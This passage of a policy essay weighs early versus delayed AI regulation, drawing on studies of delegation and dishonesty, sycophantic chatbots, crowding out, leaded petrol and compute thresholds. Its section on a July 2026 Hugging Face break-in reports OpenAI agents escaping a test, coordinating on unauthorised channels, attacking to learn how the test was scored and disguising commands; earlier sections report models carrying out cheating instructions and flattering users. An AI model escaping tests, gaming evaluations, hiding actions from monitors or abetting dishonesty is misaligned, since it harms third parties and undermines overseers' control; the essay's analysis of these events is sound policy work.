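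The AI Futures Project has also revised its dates several times. In December 2025 it postponed its forecast date for superintelligence to 2034, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns*. A few months later, in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster's median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Forecasters should revise their dates as the evidence changes, but these swings make any single date a poor basis for a plan. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and advises people to prepare for either outcome.

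Premise 3 does not depend much on the exact year. Even 2034 was less than a decade away when the group named it, and the fast change in attitudes to marriage took fifteen years. If any of these forecasts is roughly right, norms that have barely begun to form will not be ready. The premise is doubtful only if powerful AI is decades away, or if it arrives soon but society takes decades to use it.

### AI as normal technology

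In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI's effects on society will take decades. They count technologies as important as electricity and the internet as "normal". In their account, a technology affects society in stages. Researchers make a discovery, companies turn it into products, and then people and organisations learn to use those products well, which is usually the slowest stage. The economist Paul David found that American factories saw large gains from electricity only about forty years after the first power stations, once owners had rearranged buildings and work around the new motors. Forty years would be long enough for norms to change, even if they changed as slowly as norms about smoking did.

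Narayanan still holds this thesis, but with a condition. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says that the framework is correct "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, for instance through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He takes that possibility seriously but doubts that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. In a note that September, he pointed to software engineering, where many teams now have AI write nearly all of their code but still need engineers, and products have not clearly improved for users. He expects people to keep doing the work between well-defined tasks, because it is hard to specify and therefore hard to hand over to AI.

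In the same note, Narayanan says the human bottleneck is good for safety because it gives people points at which to oversee the process, but he concedes that fully closed-loop self-improvement could remove them. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argued in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that it was hard to find a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027*. There is still little middle ground, but the two camps now largely agree on what would settle the dispute. If AI research comes to run without people, the AI Futures Project expects other work to follow within months, while Narayanan thinks bottlenecks outside the laboratory would still slow things down.

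Slow diffusion delays changes in personal habits less than changes in institutions. Narayanan's delays arise because organisations have to rearrange their work, whereas a teenager can start using AI on a phone right away. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, cite surveys in which 30% of teenagers said they talk to an AI instead of a person for "serious conversations" and nearly half of respondents under 30 had asked one for relationship advice. Honesty, care and judgement in private life are therefore already being tested by systems well short of powerful AI.

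### Moral deskilling

In a 2015 article, written before today's chatbots, Vallor warned that soldiers, carers and users of digital media could lose moral judgement by leaving moral decisions to machines. She called this moral deskilling, adapting a term from the sociology of work, where deskilling meant that machines took over the skilled part of a craft and left workers to tend them. She allowed that a well-designed tool could strengthen moral judgement instead.

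Nobody seems to have tested for moral deskilling directly, which would mean following people for years. The nearest evidence concerns a technical skill. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on experienced doctors at four Polish centres who had begun to use AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In procedures done without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced AI and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so something else that changed in those months may explain the drop, but it suggests that even experts can lose some skill quite quickly. It is not known whether a parole officer's sense of fairness would fade in the same way.

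The best experiments on AI and moral conduct measure something more immediate. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, ran 13 experiments, most of them built on a simple game. Participants saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point reported, so anyone could gain by lying. Of the people who reported their own rolls, 95% were honest. Others had to delegate the reporting to a machine, and honesty then depended on how they gave their instructions:

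- About 75% were honest when they had to write an explicit rule for each number on the die.
- About 50% were honest when they picked one of three sets of example reports to train the machine on.
- About 15% were honest when they set a dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

This experiment had 597 participants. In a repetition with 801 people, participants could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and they behaved almost identically to those in the original experiment. Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to moral discomfort. Telling a machine to report a six after rolling a two is unpleasant, but someone who turns a dial towards profit can avoid thinking about how the machine will get there.

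The 15% probably overstates the effect. Only one of the dial's seven settings, the one at the accuracy end, counted as honest, so people who turned it at random would have landed there about 14% of the time. Choosing between example sets is a better test, because one set in three was honest and half of the participants chose it, which is still far below 95%.

In a further experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for human and machine agents. About a quarter asked for some cheating, and they did not ask machines for significantly more of it than they asked of humans. But the machines complied more often. Across this die game and a similar one about tax, people carried out roughly 25–40% of the instructions for full cheating, although refusing cost them money, while AI models carried out about 60% in the tax game and 95% in the die game. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o,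 Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, which are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often. Still, dishonest managers have always needed subordinates who would go along, and the reluctance of those subordinates has limited cheating in a way that statutes do not. Much of that protection would disappear if the subordinates were machines that comply.

None of this shows that anyone's character got worse. The participants played a short game for at most 60 cents, and an honest person tempted by the dial may be honest again without it. The results fit the situationist view that circumstances govern much of behaviour, and suggest that a change of interface can do more harm in an afternoon than deskilling does in a year. They also suggest a simple remedy, since 74% of participants said after trying both that they would rather do the task themselves in future.

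### Flattery and the willingness to apologise

Cheng and colleagues studied a different virtue, the readiness to admit fault. They first took 2,000 online forum posts in which the writer described a quarrel and readers voted that the writer was in the wrong. For 51% of these posts, on average, eleven AI models said the writer was not at fault.

The experiments then tested how such answers affect people. In one, 804 people read about an imaginary quarrel and an AI response that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. On a seven-point scale, flattery reduced willingness to apologise or make amends by 1.45 points (28%) for the imaginary quarrel and 0.49 points (10%) for the real one. It also made people surer that they were right, by about two points for the imaginary quarrel and one point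 for the real one. The results for real conflicts are the better guide, because those participants were talking about people they knew. Participants also rated the flattering answers about 9% higher for quality and were more inclined to use the AI again. The version published in *Science* (Cheng et al., 2026) included three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people, and the main finding held.

Both groups in each of the two earlier experiments got advice from an AI, and in the imaginary quarrel the comparison group read a reply saying they were wrong. The gap between the groups might therefore come as much from good advice making people humbler as from flattery making them prouder. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a contrary result that fits this explanation. The paper includes a preregistered study of 1,099 people that compared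 a flattering chatbot with a neutral one. After one conversation, the flattered participants blamed the other person no more than the rest did and were no worse at taking that person's perspective. Blame isn't quite the same as unwillingness to apologise, so this isn't a failed replication, but it does suggest that one flattering chat does limited damage.

Longer exposure may have a different effect. In the main part of the same research, people assigned to a flattering chatbot became less satisfied with their dealings with other people. Participants felt better understood by the people in their lives than by the chatbot, but the margin was only 0.13 points with a flattering chatbot, compared with 0.56 with a neutral one. The effect was small by the usual standards, at a quarter of a standard deviation. A separate group of 500 tried a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without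 being told which was which, and 54.6% wanted to keep talking to the flattering one. If people choose chatbots for moral guidance this way, AI looks less likely to speed up moral growth.

Warning people about a chatbot's flattery may not reduce its influence on them. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes a preregistered experiment in which 2,800 participants discussed a dispute with a flattering chatbot. Some saw no label, some saw a notice that they were talking to an AI, and others saw a warning about flattery, with or without a statement of its harms. The warnings changed what participants thought of the chatbot, but not its effect on how right they felt or on whether they meant to make amends.

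### Assistants that remember who their users were

AI might also slow changes in norms without making anyone worse. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, Google DeepMind, 2026) models a society in which everyone has a personal assistant that learns its user's values and acts on them. Because the assistant learns from the past, each piece of advice pulls the user slightly back towards the values they used to hold.

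A simple case shows how much this matters. Suppose that circumstances change at a steady speed *v*, so that the values that would suit them keep moving. At each step people close a fraction *w* of the gap between their values and the suitable ones, and the assistant pulls them back by a fraction α of the distance to its picture of them. It updates that picture at a rate λ. Once everything moves at the same speed, the picture must trail the user by *v*/λ, so the assistant pulls back by α*v*/λ at every step. The user's own learning has to make up for that as well as keep pace, and the total lag comes out as

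lag = (*v*/*w*) × (1 + α/λ).

Without assistants, the lag would be *v*/*w*. If α is 0.2 and λ is 0.1, assistants triple the lag, but assistants that update their picture almost at once would lengthen it by only about a fifth. The model also includes what Tomašev and colleagues call a trust trap. People use an assistant more when it agrees with them, so both can drift out of touch with the world while the people stay satisfied.

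These results follow from the model's assumptions, and nobody has measured α or λ in real life. The model also treats values as better the more closely they suit current conditions, although, as Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge, people are sometimes morally bound to resist the way society is going. But it adds to premise 2 a reason why the fifteen years that attitudes to marriage took to change might be too short a guide to how long norms take to change. Attitudes to marriage changed because people argued with friends and relatives and revised their views, and an assistant tuned to last year's opinions would have made each revision a little harder.

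*Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) models how AI that behaves morally could also change a society's morals without weakening any individual's. In the model, the AI changes which actions are open to people and what they gain from them, and over generations this changes how common moral preferences are in the population. If the model is right, experiments on individuals could fail to detect the change.

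### Laws that form habits

Legislators can try to make norms change faster. Aristotle thought this was their main job. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* he writes that lawgivers make citizens good by forming habits in them, and that a good constitution differs from a bad one in doing this well. He thought most adults, like children, need laws to form their habits, since most people respond more readily to compulsion than to argument. On this view the rule comes first, people obey it for poor reasons, and with practice they come to see its point.

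Modern legal scholars such as Cass Sunstein and Richard McAdams describe a quicker mechanism. People learn from a law what their community approves of, and this can change their behaviour even when the penalty is trivial. The economist Patricia Funk found an example in Switzerland, where some cantons used to fine people a token amount for not voting. Turnout dropped noticeably when they abolished the duty to vote, even though the fine was so small that hardly anyone can have voted just to avoid it.

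Ireland's ban on smoking in workplaces, including pubs, supports Aristotle fairly well. Geoffrey Fong and colleagues surveyed Irish smokers shortly before the ban began in March 2004 and again about a year later. Support for a total ban in pubs rose from 13% to 46% among these smokers, even though they now had to go outside to smoke. Opinion usually moves far more slowly. But the ban came four decades after the Surgeon General's report, when most people already accepted that smoke was harmful, so legislators were completing a change that others had begun.

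Studies of same-sex marriage are more mixed. Margaret Tankard and Elizabeth Levy Paluck found that the US Supreme Court's 2015 ruling changed what people thought other Americans believed, but not their own attitudes. Eugene Ofosu and colleagues, using tests taken by about a million people, found that bias against gay people was already falling and fell roughly twice as fast after a state legalised same-sex marriage itself. In states where the Court imposed the change, bias rose after the ruling. Law seems to speed up a norm that is already spreading and may provoke resistance where it isn't. An early AI law would often come before the norm it supports had begun to spread, so it might meet resistance.

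### The day-care fine

Economists have a more serious worry, called crowding out. When an authority starts paying people for something they did out of decency, or penalizing them for not doing it, the decency may disappear.

The standard example is Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini's study of ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. *A Fine Is a Price* (2000) tracked the centres for twenty weeks. Parents were supposed to collect their children by 4 p.m., and a teacher had to wait if they were late. For the first four weeks the researchers only counted late arrivals. Then six centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, about $2.70 at the time, for parents who were more than ten minutes late, while the other four changed nothing. Late arrivals at the six centres climbed for a few weeks and settled at nearly twice the old level, with no such rise at the other four. The six centres dropped the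 fine at the start of the seventeenth week, but lateness stayed just as high.

Gneezy and Rustichini offered two explanations. One is that parents had not known what would happen if they were often late, and perhaps feared that the centre would ask them to leave. When the centre introduced a small fine, they concluded that they could expect nothing worse. The other is that parents had seen the teacher's waiting as a kindness they shouldn't abuse. The fine turned it into a service with a low price, since a babysitter cost 15 to 20 shekels an hour. When the fine ended, the service became free.

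If parents had merely learned that the consequences were mild, a heavy fine would have worked. If the fine had changed the meaning of being late, a heavy one might have reduced lateness but still destroyed the goodwill. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, but a Swiss survey points towards a change of meaning. In 1993, Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked residents whether they would accept a nuclear waste store near their town, and 50.8% said yes. When the researchers mentioned compensation of thousands of francs a year, only 24.6% did. The sum was large, so support is unlikely to have fallen because the offer was too small.

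The day-care study doesn't prove that penalties generally backfire, though people often cite it as if it did. It covered ten centres in one city, and the researchers watched for only four weeks after the fine ended. Small charges sometimes work extremely well. In 2002 Ireland put a levy of 15 cents on plastic shopping bags, and use fell by about 90%. The government had explained the environmental purpose beforehand, and shoppers came to see taking a bag as slightly shameful, whereas the parents in Haifa seem to have taken the fine as permission to pick up their children late.

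### How far this carries over to AI

A rule can crowd out a norm only if the norm already exists, and many uses of AI don't have one yet. Students, for example, have no settled custom about how much help from a chatbot is too much. A school that makes a rule has little goodwill to destroy and may well establish the first standard, as in Aristotle's case. The danger is greater in professions that already have good habits. If a statute lists ten tests that a model must pass, engineers who used to investigate anything odd may run only those ten. This is a guess by analogy with parents and residents, and nobody has run the experiment on engineers.

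AI companies also differ from parents in that they already treat most penalties as costs, so a small fine for hiding a safety incident would probably act as a price from the first day. Legislators should therefore avoid small, fixed penalties for serious misconduct and state plainly that the conduct is wrong. Company staff may care about more than cost, however, and a law that protects engineers who raise an alarm would support those motives without offering a financial reward.

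The experiments on delegation and flattery suggest which rules could build habits. Labels are the easiest rule to write but, on the 2026 evidence, would do little against flattery. Köbis and colleagues propose always giving people the option not to delegate, and avoiding interfaces that let users claim ignorance of what the machine will do. A tax authority could apply this by requiring software to have people enter their declared income themselves, so that they keep practising honest reporting. There is also a case for shared rules where acting well alone puts a person at too great a disadvantage. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) uses game theory to show how people who each sensibly save time by not checking an AI's work can together end up with lower standards of truth than any of them wanted. If a profession requires checking, nobody is penalised for being the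 only one who does it.

The day-care centres in the Haifa study repealed their fine for lateness completely and at no cost, but parents went on arriving late through the study's last four weeks. This is the study's most troubling result for AI policy, because lawmakers often treat repeal as the safeguard against a bad early rule.

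## What waiting costs

People who prefer to wait before regulating a technology expect that a legislature can correct a practice later if it proves harmful. It often can, but it may have less power to do so if the practice has become entrenched by then, as Collingridge feared.

Delay therefore does damage in two ways. People suffer harm before a rule arrives, and the chance that a good rule will ever arrive may fall. Suppose a practice does 10 units of harm a year. A legislature could certainly stop it today, but in five years it will have only a 70% chance of doing so, and if it fails the practice will last another 40 years. Waiting leads to 50 units of harm during the delay and an expected 0.3 × 400 = 120 units afterwards. Someone who counted only the first five years would miss most of the cost. (The numbers are invented, and if the chance of correction doesn't fall, the 120 disappears.)

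Permanent harm is different from a permanent loss of control. A government ban on lead does not reverse the brain damage a child has already suffered, but it still protects children who have not yet been exposed.

### How a practice becomes hard to change

When regulators wait, the first problem is usually that people come to depend on the technology. In August 2025 OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, a chatbot model known for flattering its users, and so many people protested that the company restored it for paying customers within days. It did not retire the model from ChatGPT until February 2026. These users had known GPT-4o for little more than a year, and OpenAI itself wanted the change. A regulator who ordered such a change against the company's wishes would face opposition from both the company and its users.

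Companies also build their business around what users have come to expect. A firm that earns money from the time people spend with its chatbot hires staff and raises capital based on that income. A limit on flattery might have meant a few weeks of retraining the chatbot at the start, but now it threatens the firm's revenue.

A firm with that much to lose will spend money on politics. Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, argues that elected officials listen to groups that can deliver votes, directly or through donations. An industry's influence depends on how many voters work in it or supply it, how much the public likes it, how much money it has, and whether its voters live where elections are close. Money alone can bring considerable influence, and Callander points out that the cryptocurrency industry became the largest political contributor in the 2024 US elections. Lori Yue and Kate Wang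 found that young industries also form trade associations and seek out state or local governments that favour their proposals, according to Columbia Business School's *how new industries are shaping regulations*.

Political influence can lock in a technology as well as the rules. Callander expects the first companies in a market to lobby for standards that suit their own technical approach. Later companies then copy that approach so that nobody can use the standards against them. As a result, a safer AI design might never get a proper trial.

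### When warnings start to look normal

Meanwhile, people inside AI companies get used to the risk. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. People break a safety norm, nothing bad happens, and after enough repetitions they stop seeing it as a breach. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) lists four causes. Pressure to deliver makes safety work look like an obstacle, past success looks like proof of safety, bad news does not reach the people who could act on it, and outside inspectors grow too close to those they inspect.

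Vaughan developed the idea from the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986. Engineers had seen hot gas erode the rubber seals in the booster rockets on earlier flights, but each safe return made the erosion seem more acceptable. On the night before the launch, engineers who feared the cold would stiffen the seals had to prove that it was unsafe to fly, when managers should have had to prove that it was safe. The shuttle broke apart after 73 seconds, and all seven astronauts died. The previous 24 shuttle flights had returned safely, but even if each had carried a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, there would have been about a 38% chance of all 24 returning safely (0.96²⁴). The record was therefore much weaker evidence of safety than it seemed.

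Barkett and colleagues see all four causes at work in AI companies, which largely write, run and enforce their own safety tests. They compare this to the Boeing 737 MAX, which had two crashes, one in 2018 and one in 2019. Boeing employees had carried out much of the safety analysis that the US aviation regulator was supposed to oversee. The comparison is reasonable, but the regulator had long-established standards that Boeing could fall short of. AI has few settled norms, so the danger may be that whatever companies do now becomes the norm.

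A disaster can break a political deadlock because voters who had ignored a subject start to care about it. In 1937 more than 100 Americans died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine that its maker had dissolved in a poisonous solvent and never tested for safety. The next year Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. Congress had been considering a new drug law since 1933, so it had most of a bill ready. Legislators who haven't prepared must write rules quickly in response to the disaster, and those rules may be poorly suited to later ones.

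### Why the regulator may not learn enough

Waiting makes most sense if the regulator will know more later. But the people who understand a new technology best usually work for the firms that hope to sell it. Callander and Li (2024), in *Regulating an Innovative Industry*, model a regulator who has to decide whether to approve an innovation. One firm, the incumbent, already leads the existing market. The incumbent and its rivals have each developed a version of the new product, and the best version will take the whole market if the regulator approves. Events happen in this order:

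1. Chance determines the quality of each version. The firms see the results, but the regulator does not.
2. Each firm recommends approval, recommends prohibition or stays silent.
3. The regulator decides.

Firms want profit. The regulator wants a good product, whoever makes it, and suffers an extra penalty if the winning product is bad enough to harm society.

A rival earns nothing unless the regulator approves, so it recommends approval whenever its version would win, even if that version is harmful. The regulator therefore learns nothing about quality from the rival's advice. The incumbent has a good business to lose, so it recommends approval only if its own version would win and would be better than today's product. The regulator can trust the incumbent's recommendations to approve, but the incumbent also opposes good innovations that would let a rival replace it.

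Let *F* be the chance that any one version is worse than today's product, and *n* the number of firms. At least one version is better with probability 1 − *F*ⁿ. Each firm is equally likely to have the best version, so the incumbent recommends approval with probability (1 − *F*ⁿ)/*n*. If *F* is one half and the incumbent is the only firm, this probability is 50%, and the incumbent reports every improvement. With ten firms, an improvement almost certainly exists, but the incumbent recommends approval only about 10% of the time. A very cautious regulator, who prohibits innovations by default, will then block nearly all the good ones.

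Most governments allow AI by default, which reverses the problem. The regulator in the model then prohibits an innovation only if no firm recommends it. If there are ten firms and every version is worse than today's product, nine times in ten a rival will have the best of the bad versions and will still urge approval. More firms make it less likely that every version is bad, but Callander and Li note that the risk may remain if all the firms are uncertain about the same thing. That seems likely for AI, since developers often don't know how their own systems will behave.

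They suggest that a regulator could let the incumbent sell the new product alone for a while, or buy a rival with a better version, so that it has less reason to oppose a good innovation. More competition in the old market would also help, by making the incumbent's advice less important.

### The race between learning and influence

The regulator in that model decides only once, and the industry never becomes more powerful. In a 2025 essay without equations, Callander considers an industry whose power grows. He assumes that policymakers discover harms mainly as people develop and use the technology more, which economists call learning by doing. As the industry grows, a policymaker learns which rule would be best, but the industry also gains the power to block it, so she may learn this too late to act.

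Slowing the industry down may therefore not help by itself. If knowledge of its harms and its political power both depend only on the industry's size, slower growth delays both and leads to the same outcome later. That outcome depends on whether the industry is still politically weak when it is large enough for its harms to show. Laboratory research would change this if it revealed harms without wider use, but Callander thinks such research can reveal only a limited amount.

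Callander therefore proposes ways to weaken the link between size and power. Legislators could give authority over AI to an independent agency, preferably a new one, before the industry is strong enough to choose its own regulator. He asks how different American finance might look if Congress had created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau before the abuses of the 2000s. Governments could also keep the part of the industry with the most money separate from the part with the most jobs and public sympathy.

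He hopes that a divided industry would reveal more information because its parts would lobby against each other. This seems to conflict with his finding with Li that more competitors mean less information. Both could be right, since companies that train models and companies that build apps on them don't always compete in the same market.

Growth also creates opponents. Jedlička (2026) criticises scenarios in which AI gradually takes power from people who never seriously resist, because he thinks people notice and organise against it (*Why do we need social singularity?*). This is a good objection to any claim that entrenchment is automatic, but opponents don't always organise in time. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) argue in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* that companies have already captured AI regulation in many ways.

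### Leaded petrol

Lead in petrol shows how long the whole process can take. General Motors promoted tetraethyl lead from the early 1920s as an additive that stopped engines from knocking, and workers who made it soon began to die. At a refinery in Bayway, New Jersey, five workers died and 80% of those affected had convulsions, according to *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*. Production paused briefly. In April 1925 the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that leaded petrol would be "in nearly universal use before the public and the government awakens". A federal hearing followed in May, but sales went ahead. Mielke (2018) writes in *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* that Henderson's prediction had come true by 1950.

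Ignorance only partly explains the delay. Rosner and Markowitz show in *A 'Gift of God'?* that scientists, officials and company leaders were already arguing about the danger in the 1920s. But Henderson could not have proved his case, because nobody could measure small enough amounts of lead before the 1940s. The companies took advantage of this uncertainty and held off limits on lead for fifty years. Bridbord and Hanson (2009) recall in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* that the lead industry blamed poisoned workers for careless habits and paid for most of the research on lead and health. Executives also said there was no alternative to lead, which *Ethyl lead gas history* calls false.

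Two changes around 1970 ended the stalemate. Congress passed the Clean Air Act, and the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) became the first federal body with a clear mandate to act. Carmakers also needed catalytic converters to meet limits on other pollutants, and lead ruined the converters. The car industry, which had promoted lead in the 1920s, now had a reason to want unleaded petrol.

Bridbord and Hanson drafted the EPA's health rule on leaded petrol in their first years out of university. A lobbyist for an additive maker offered Hanson a much better-paid job, and lawyers for the industry questioned Bridbord under oath for two days. The agency proposed limits in February 1972 and finished the rule only after a court gave it 30 days to decide. The EPA (1973) limited lead to an average of 1.7 grams a gallon by July 1975 and 0.6 grams by July 1978. The EPA (1985) cut the limit for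 leaded petrol from 1.10 grams a gallon to 0.10, and the EPA (1996) completed the phase-out.

*Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood* (McFarland, Hauer and Reuben, 2022) estimates that more than 170 million Americans alive in 2015 had blood lead above the level of clinical concern as small children. It also estimates that lead had reduced the population's IQ by a total of 824 million points, an average of 2.6 per person and 5.9 among those born between 1966 and 1970. These figures cover lead from every source, including paint and pipes, though petrol was the main one for most of the period. Duke Today's *20th century lead exposure damaged american mental health* (2024) reports further estimated effects on mental health and personality.

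In the United States, nearly all of this was harm done during the delay, because the government eventually recovered the power to act. Other countries took longer. According to the UN Environment Programme's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021), 117 countries still used leaded petrol in 2002, and the last of them, Algeria, stopped in July 2021. The programme cites an estimate that ending its use prevents more than 1.2 million premature deaths a year.

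### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in did far less damage, and its consequences are still unfolding. Researchers had warned for years that AI systems might find weaknesses in software and combine them into an attack. In the opinion piece *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, Branch (2026) says that policymakers often treated this as a problem for the future. In June, the Trump administration had asked developers to voluntarily let the government review their most advanced models before release. But the OpenAI agents broke out during a test, and one of the models behind them was an internal prototype, so a review just before release could have come too late.

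There had been more specific warning signs. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* reports that agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May. METR, which investigated the incident, did not determine when OpenAI found out. Senator Josh Hawley alleges that staff knew and let the tests continue, which would be normalization of deviance much as Vaughan described it. If staff did not know, OpenAI's monitoring was poor.

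METR found that more than 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work separately, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test was scored. In roughly 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents had successfully disguised some of the commands they ran, though only on a small scale. *OpenAI models autonomously hacked into different AI company* (Rowe, 2026) quotes OpenAI as expecting such attacks to become more common. Anthropic soon reported that its models had got out of test environments three times, according to FedScoop's *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack*.

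Politicians responded quickly at first. OpenAI disclosed the breach on 21 July, and Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, reported a bill on 23 July. Its sponsors, a Democrat and a Republican, wanted large developers to keep the ability to shut down their systems. According to HotHardware's *Lawmakers Push AI Kill Switch Bill Following OpenAI Security Breach*, developers would have 15 days to report an incident, and the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying the order.

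The bill might not have stopped the break-in that prompted it. An off switch helps only if someone knows to use it, and Branch notes that the intrusion went undetected for days. According to HotHardware, the bill applies to companies that offer the technology to third parties and earn at least $500 million a year from it. Hawley says an internal model was involved in 95% of the attack activity, and it is unclear whether the bill would cover such a model before release.

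After that, Congress moved more slowly. Ten weeks after the disclosure, a Senate subcommittee was still gathering facts. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that senators disagreed about whether slowing AI would give China the lead.

The break-in raised awareness, which gives some support to people who would rather wait for visible harm. Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, argued that campaigners had used up political goodwill on dangers nobody could yet see, and that medium-sized harms would raise awareness anyway. He would have used the early years to build expert government institutions, and he admits that his argument is weaker if dangerous abilities arrive in a sudden jump.

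### Courts and existing law

Existing laws still apply to AI companies while new rules are pending. Hawley told the hearing that under ordinary American doctrine "if you break it, you pay for it", and the law professor Paul Ohm said that existing laws may offer some ways to hold developers liable. A day earlier, a legal advocacy group had sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law, asking the court to bar the company's agents from accessing other people's systems without permission. OpenAI says the suit has no merit. A company that lies about what its chatbot can do also risks prosecution under consumer law.

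Liability works best when victims know they have been harmed, can show who harmed them and can collect damages. Hugging Face is in that position, but the children who breathed lead were not, because no family could have traced a few lost IQ points to one refiner. Callander and Li's pessimism does not extend to innovations whose harms are small and clear enough for liability to restrain firms, which they set aside. If a catastrophe cost more than the company was worth, the threat of damages would be too weak to restrain it.

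### Late corrections and missing cases

Some late corrections are surprisingly cheap. Industry witnesses warned that the lead rule would endanger as many as 50 refineries, but it was blamed for closing only one, which was small and old. Companies have a reason to exaggerate the cost of changing. Even when the correction is cheap, though, the delay can do harm, as the figures for lost IQ show. How easily an AI system can be corrected depends on how it was released. A company can alter a chatbot on its own servers much faster than a refiner can rebuild a plant, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

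The hardest objection to answer is that writers choose these cases because delay went badly. Barkett and colleagues concede that the disasters they study show how organisations drift towards failure, but not how often. Historians rarely write about warnings that came to nothing. Governments let mobile phones spread for decades despite fears that they caused brain tumours, and researchers have found no good evidence that they do. To estimate how often waiting ends badly, someone would have to list technologies that drew serious warnings, however they turned out, and count the failures. An estimate based only on lead and *Challenger* would probably be too high.

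## How early regulation can lock in errors

Laws can entrench mistakes too. The argument for waiting to regulate AI has three premises:

1. Rules written early in a technology's life are often wrong.
2. Wrong rules persist.
3. While they last, they cost more than the harm they prevent.

Therefore, legislators should wait until they know more.

The harm from a bad rule depends heavily on how long it lasts. Suppose a rule does 4 more units of harm than good each year, and the legislature has the same chance of repealing it each year. If that chance is one in two, the rule will last two years on average and do 8 units of net harm. If it is one in twenty, the rule will last twenty years on average and do 80. So someone can agree that early rules are often wrong and still support them if legislatures fix their mistakes quickly.

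A rule can go wrong by aiming at the wrong target, writing a mistaken moral view into law, shielding established firms from competitors, or depriving people of benefits.

### A moving target

The European Union's AI Act is the main example in Leicht's *A Moving Target* (2025). When the European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, most AI systems did one job each, so the draft sorted them by use. Software that ranked job applicants counted as high-risk, while a spam filter did not. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, while legislators were still negotiating, and a single model could now do both jobs. The legislators added late provisions on general-purpose models. Developers then found that letting a finished model compute for longer on each question gave better answers, and they began releasing improvements continually. Leicht writes that these changes made the new provisions onerous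 and confusing, so that a code of practice had to adjust them.

Leicht doubts that legislators could have avoided this by paying closer attention. The best chips suit almost any kind of AI, so legislators can tell little from a new data centre about how its owner will use it. Some breakthroughs become public only when a company puts them into a product. Effects on jobs or growth are easier to see, but they might arrive suddenly, after many months in which AI systems fell just short of causing them. Leicht concludes that nobody yet knows enough to regulate AI comprehensively. He nevertheless opposed the proposed US moratorium on state AI laws and supports smaller steps such as transparency rules.

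He accepts that his point about sudden effects also counts against waiting for evidence. His history supports a narrower conclusion than the one he draws. The parts of the Act that describe a technology have aged worse than the parts that describe a use. An employer who rejects people because of a biased score wrongs them whether the score comes from a simple classifier or the latest agent. Jason Furman, an economist who advised President Obama, similarly recommends in *Regulating AI: Six Principles and Their Consequences* that existing regulators look at results in their own fields, such as medicine or road safety, rather than at inputs and methods.

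### What a compute threshold counts

A compute threshold is a rule that applies to AI models trained with more than a stated amount of computation. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, as reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, the law presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The developer must then assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. California's Senate Bill 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing in part that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. Leicht thinks the most advanced models of 2025 would have been hard to classify under the bill if it had become law.

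Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, explains why. He offers a rule of thumb for comparing computation spent on training with extra computation spent at run time:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude in training + 0.7 × extra orders of magnitude at run time.

The calculation treats each extra order of magnitude (factor of ten) of computation used to run a model as equivalent to 0.7 orders of magnitude of extra training computation. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations, which neither law would cover, would therefore perform nearly as well as one trained with 10²⁷ if it were run with 10,000 times the usual computation (24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8). It would need only about 27 times the usual computation to match a model at the EU threshold.

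Ord adds three limits. With many techniques, performance stops improving after a while however much computation the user adds. The extra computation also helps most with problems whose answers are easy to check, as in mathematics and programming. And it is expensive, so few people could use a small model this way on a large scale, though a well-funded group with one dangerous task would not need to.

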